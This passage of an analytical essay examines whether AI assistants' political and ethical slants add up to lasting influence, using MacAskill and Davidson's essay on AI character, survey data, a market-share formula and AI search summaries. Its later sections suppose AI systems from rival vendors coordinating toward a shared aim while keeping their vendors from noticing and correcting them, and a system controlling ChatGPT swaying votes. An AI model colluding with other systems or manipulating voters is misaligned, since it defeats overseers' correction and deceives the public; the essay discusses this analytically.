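Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean towards either party. So if most assistants have the same political slant, that slant has a similar chance of reaching supporters of both parties.

### Whether competition decides how assistants behave

The formula takes each vendor's push as given, but MacAskill and Davidson ask how much choice vendors have over it. Their essay is about AI character, which they define as an AI system's stable tendencies in situations that call for ethical judgement. They think companies' decisions about character could have a large effect on society, though they also consider the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave those decisions with little effect.

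According to this objection, companies must offer whatever sells, which could be assistants that rarely refuse and often flatter, or ones that each user can customise. Users also limit what an assistant's character can do. Someone who knows what she wants can ignore its advice, split a task into pieces that look harmless, or retrain an open model. In MacAskill and Davidson's example, an AI company is deciding how much computing power to devote to safety research. They think an AI adviser might nudge the decision, but they expect the market and the company's leaders to matter far more.

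If competition does force vendors to behave alike, it shrinks the vendor-specific components of influence but leaves a shared one. Suppose people prefer an assistant that reassures them. Every vendor will then offer one, and a user who wants to be challenged will have no alternative. Competition would have prevented any one company from shaping its assistant as it planned, but it would also have created an influence common to all the assistants. The objection to MacAskill and Davidson could therefore be right without supporting the churn argument.

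They reply that competition leaves companies plenty of room to differ. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok differ in meaningful ways, and companies with very different cultures succeed. Market pressure is especially weak in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, because customers seldom see how an assistant behaves in one. It is also weak when a behaviour annoys users, but not enough to make them leave.

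ChatGPT's churn rose only slightly when it introduced advertisements, which supports this reply. A slight slant in answers about taxation, which most users would never notice, would probably drive away even fewer customers.

Training text, as well as competition, may limit a company's choices. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, xAI instructed Grok in 2025 to make "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that the media are biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI reversed many of the changes. Grok 4 still scored left of centre in one analysis. The Argument attributes this to the text that models learn from, in which newspapers and academic publishers are overrepresented. MacAskill and Davidson also allow that training text may steer models towards a few types of character.

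Grok's positions in the Swedish study suggest that this limit is not absolute. A determined company can apparently change its model's positions on some subjects, though less easily than it can rewrite an instruction.

### Companies that copy one another

MacAskill and Davidson expect powerful AI to come from a handful of leading companies, which may copy whatever works for the others. There might even be a single leader at the decisive time. The Argument adds that the researchers at these companies come largely from the same few thousand people, who often trained at the same institutions and move between the companies.

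Copying can turn a vendor-specific component of influence into a shared one. If assistant A handles moral questions in an unusual way and rival vendors copy it, people will still encounter that approach after they leave A. The original decision could then continue to influence people even if A's vendor lost all its customers.

However, companies have much more reason to copy features that attract customers than a slant nobody has noticed. Copying is therefore more likely to preserve a popular style than a hidden slant, unless a company trains its model on a rival's answers and picks up the slant by accident. In the experiments on subliminal learning, this happened much less reliably between models that started from different weights.

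The prediction of a single leader is harder to test because it concerns a time when AI may be advancing much faster. MacAskill and Davidson think markets may then have no time to eliminate choices that make only a small difference to profits. But if vendors also replace their models faster, each model will have less time to affect people, so fast progress will help a choice last only if the next model keeps it.

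### Expectations that early assistants create

They also reply that competition depends on what people have come to expect. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill describes a range of possible AI systems, from something like a hammer, which does whatever its holder wants, to an AI with goals entirely its own. The essay suggests that the public could settle on more than one point in between.

If early assistants show ethical commitments, people may be horrified when a later one helps with something wrong, and companies will avoid building one that would. If early assistants instead do anything legal that a user asks, people may come to see AI as an extension of their own will. A company whose assistant objected to a lawful but questionable request would then seem to be selling a faulty product.

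The campaign to keep GPT-4o is some evidence for this reply, but it was about the model's warm manner. There is less evidence that assistants have changed what people expect of AI on ethical questions.

Attitudes to AI don't simply follow use. In the American survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%) and also the most likely to expect AI to affect society negatively (48%). By contrast, Asian Americans used chatbots more than any other ethnic group and were the only one in which more people expected AI to help them personally than to harm them. These comparisons can't separate the effect of using chatbots from other differences between the groups, but they give no sign that familiarity reliably makes people accept AI.

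### What critics of the essay said

Some readers objected that a company's written description of its AI's character has little effect on the AI. They argued that a model's behaviour comes mostly from the training that makes it good at useful tasks, which companies choose in order to compete. Another reader thought that a stable character could survive this training and even become firmer, because the model learns partly from its own outputs. If the first group is right, companies may not be able to produce the character that MacAskill and Davidson's loose constraints leave them free to choose.

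Other readers doubted that the character of today's models would carry over to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. One of the pair agreed that it is hard to shape a superintelligent system's character directly, because slightly less capable AI systems will do the later work and erase the effects of what people do now. He expects today's assistants to matter mainly by affecting who builds the later systems, which institutions exist then, and what people believe.

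This is a large concession about whether influence survives, because it means most of the lasting influence would pass through people and institutions instead of through successive models. A law passed because of an assistant's advice could last for decades, but a change of opinion that led to no law or decision would mostly fade if it behaved like the effects in the persuasion experiments.

### From the reach of AI to the reach of one system

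Even if the layer argument shows that people will keep using assistants and that assistants will keep pushing them in some common direction, it doesn't follow that any particular system will get what it prefers. That inference is the argument's weakest step, and it matters most to people who worry about an AI system with aims of its own.

Suppose that assistant A favours "yes" in a series of referendums and that its users have learned to ask it before they vote. They then switch to assistant B, which favours "no", and keep the habit of asking. AI can still influence their votes, but the habit they formed with A now helps the "no" side.

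Even if all assistants influence users in the same direction, that influence may not serve anyone's aims. The Argument compares AI with the printing press. Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the 14th century and 217 million in the century after 1500. Printing helped make London's English the standard and reduce variation in written English. But it spread Luther's pamphlets as well as the laws and tax records of centralised states. Printing had lasting effects, some of them common across printers, but no printer inherited the influence of all the others.

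The Argument uses the comparison to make a different point. It acknowledges that users can ask the same few assistants to argue for opposite positions, but says this variety doesn't make production any less centralised. That is a good reason to care about who controls the leading companies, though it isn't evidence that those companies or their models are now pursuing a common goal.

Users' instructions also limit an assistant's influence, as the Swedish study found, but they limit it less when the user is undecided. MacAskill and Davidson describe a voter who has only weak views about the candidates and about how to choose between them. Such a voter would accept many different kinds of answer.

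A voter could ask the assistant for other points of view, but this only partly solves the problem. Sourati and colleagues review studies in which researchers asked models to speak for particular groups. The models often gave something like the group's average view, left out disagreements within the group, and sometimes repeated outsiders' stereotypes of it. A voter who asks for the other side's case may therefore get a narrower range of arguments than she would hear from its supporters.

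### How far vendors' pushes cancel

If vendors have no common aim, their separate slants should partly cancel. Suppose each vendor's slant has the same size D and is equally likely to point either way, whatever the others do. The typical size of their combined effect on users (its root mean square) is then

D × √(Σ sᵢ²).

With ten equally popular vendors, each sᵢ is 0.1 and the combined effect is 0.32D, so about two thirds of a typical vendor's push cancels out. Cancellation is much weaker in the real market because one assistant gets more than half of the visits. Based on Similarweb's shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the combined effect was about 0.73D in October 2025 and 0.62D in September 2026. Including the smaller assistants would hardly change either figure.

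The growth of ChatGPT's rivals thus reduced the typical vendor-specific push by only about 15%. How much these pushes cancel out depends on how evenly people divide their use among assistants, so a dozen new assistants with 1% of use each would make little difference.

Influence can also affect individuals even when it cancels out across a population. If half of a country's users move 3 points towards "yes" and the other half move 3 points towards "no", the average doesn't change, but the two halves end up 6 points further apart.

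### How one system could inherit the whole audience

A later system could gain the influence of the entire AI layer if one vendor took over the market, if many brands used the same model, or if systems from different vendors acted together.

A vendor with the whole market would expose every user to the same slant. In the example with c at 1, the total push would rise from 1.064 to 1.5 if everyone used ChatGPT. The market has moved away from a single vendor, but ChatGPT's share of visits understates how many people it can reach. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 49% use any chatbot, so about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT at least sometimes.

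This matters for influence that needs only one conversation. A system in control of ChatGPT could reach nine in ten American chatbot users, even if many of them asked other chatbots most of their questions. Before an election, that might be enough to change some votes.

When several brands can use the same model, that model could reach more users without anyone switching brands. Suppose four brands each have a quarter of all use. One brand's model has a d of +0.5, and the other three brands' models have a d of −0.5, so the vendor-specific part of the push is −0.25. If two of those three brands switch to the first brand's model, the vendor-specific part becomes +0.25, and their customers may not notice the change.

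When the model determines the slant, the formula should therefore use each model's share instead of each brand's. MacAskill and Davidson note that many companies building products on the same few models could give users a wider range of characters, but that the companies that make the models would ultimately decide how wide that range is. Open-weight models are an exception.

A model can also quickly lose the users it reaches through other companies' products, as Claude did when Lindy dropped it. To keep them, it would have to remain attractive to those companies, which compare prices and run tests more often than ordinary users do.

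Coordination between systems is the most speculative possibility. MacAskill and Davidson's definition of character covers a group of AI systems that work together as if they were one. To influence people in this way, assistants from competing vendors would need a common aim, a way to act on it together, and a way to keep their vendors from noticing and correcting them. Each vendor would also profit from exposing a rival's assistant.

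Assistants can give similar answers because they were trained on similar text, so the similarity is not evidence of coordination. But if the systems did coordinate, the vendor-specific components of their influence would all point in the same direction, and adding more vendors would no longer make those components cancel out. Switching between the coordinated assistants would then not protect a user.

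### Giving up assistants altogether

Switching vendors lets a user avoid one vendor's slant, but she can avoid the influence all assistants share only by no longer using them. Surveys show that many people don't use assistants, but not how many of them used to. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed in 2025, 61% of people had tried a generative AI system and 34% had used one in the past week. The 27% who had tried one but not used it that week include both people who have given up AI and people who use it once a month.

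Americans who don't use chatbots mostly give reasons unrelated to influence. In the 2026 survey, 60% of them called lack of interest a major reason, 54% mentioned worries about their personal information, and 45% said they didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. The survey asked about only five reasons, and fear that a chatbot might change one's opinions was not among them, though distrust of its accuracy comes closest.

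Among employed Americans, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them can't easily stop because their employers require it. They might avoid asking a chatbot about politics, but that would protect their political opinions more than their writing style.

People who give up assistants also still encounter the assistants' habits of wording in what others write. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers as people have used language models more. This indirect influence is probably weaker than that of a conversation with an assistant, but nobody can avoid it by switching vendors.

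### AI answers in search

Many people who haven't chosen an assistant still get AI-written answers from their search engine. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) compares age groups in the same February survey.

| Age | Use chatbots | Read AI search summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 59% |
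| 65 and over | 23% | 38% |
| All US adults | 49% | 60% |

At least 11% of adults, and at least 15% of people aged 65 and over, read the summaries without using a chatbot. These minimums assume that every chatbot user also reads the summaries. Some presumably don't, so the real figures are probably higher. Another 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had read a summary.

Whether people see these answers depends heavily on the search company. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 54% of people in the six countries it surveyed had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, compared with 34% who had used a generative AI system. The share who had seen a search answer was 70% in Argentina, 64% in the UK and 61% in the United States, but 29% in France, where Google had not introduced its AI Overviews. By March 2026, Google had introduced them in every other country in the institute's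 later news survey, but still not in France.

The French figure suggests that a decision by a company or government could shrink the AI layer much faster than individual users could by leaving. But it also shows that leaving out Google's summaries doesn't remove all AI from search. French respondents may have seen AI answers from other search engines, or mistaken ordinary search results for AI.

People often rely on AI summaries without checking the sources. Half of those who had seen AI answers said they trusted them. A third said they always or often clicked through to a source, while 28% said they rarely or never did. Many said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. Browsing records suggest that people check less than they say. The Argument cites a March 2025 study in which users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared. They ended their browsing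 session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

A search summary probably influences people less than a conversation does, because it is short and doesn't respond to the reader's doubts. It can still matter, since a short message from GPT-4o changed opinions in one of the British experiments. But GPT-4o wrote that message to persuade people, which a search summary usually isn't meant to do.

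The formula can include search with one more term:

P = u × (c + Σ sᵢdᵢ) + v × g.

Here v is the share of people who read AI search answers, and g is the average push those answers give a reader. Suppose c is 1 and the vendor-specific part is 0.064, as in the September example, and g is 0.1. With the American figures of 49% for u and 60% for v, assistants contribute 0.52 to the total and search adds 0.06. If a typical person gave up assistants but kept reading search answers, the push on her would fall from 1.164 to 0.1, a drop of about nine tenths. This result depends on the invented value of g, which no study has measured for everyday searches.

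Google also supplies more of the AI answers people read than Gemini's share of assistant visits suggests, because Gemini writes the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Only about a quarter of American adults use Gemini as a chatbot, but a person who leaves it for Claude, or stops using assistants entirely, may still read its answers in search every day.

Google limits this influence in one area that matters for politics by turning off AI Overviews for some news searches, especially about breaking stories, and showing links to news reports instead. Someone searching for the latest referendum poll might get newspaper articles, but someone asking what the referendum is about might get Gemini's summary. They could scroll past the summary or use another search engine, though the search experiment suggests that few people would switch.
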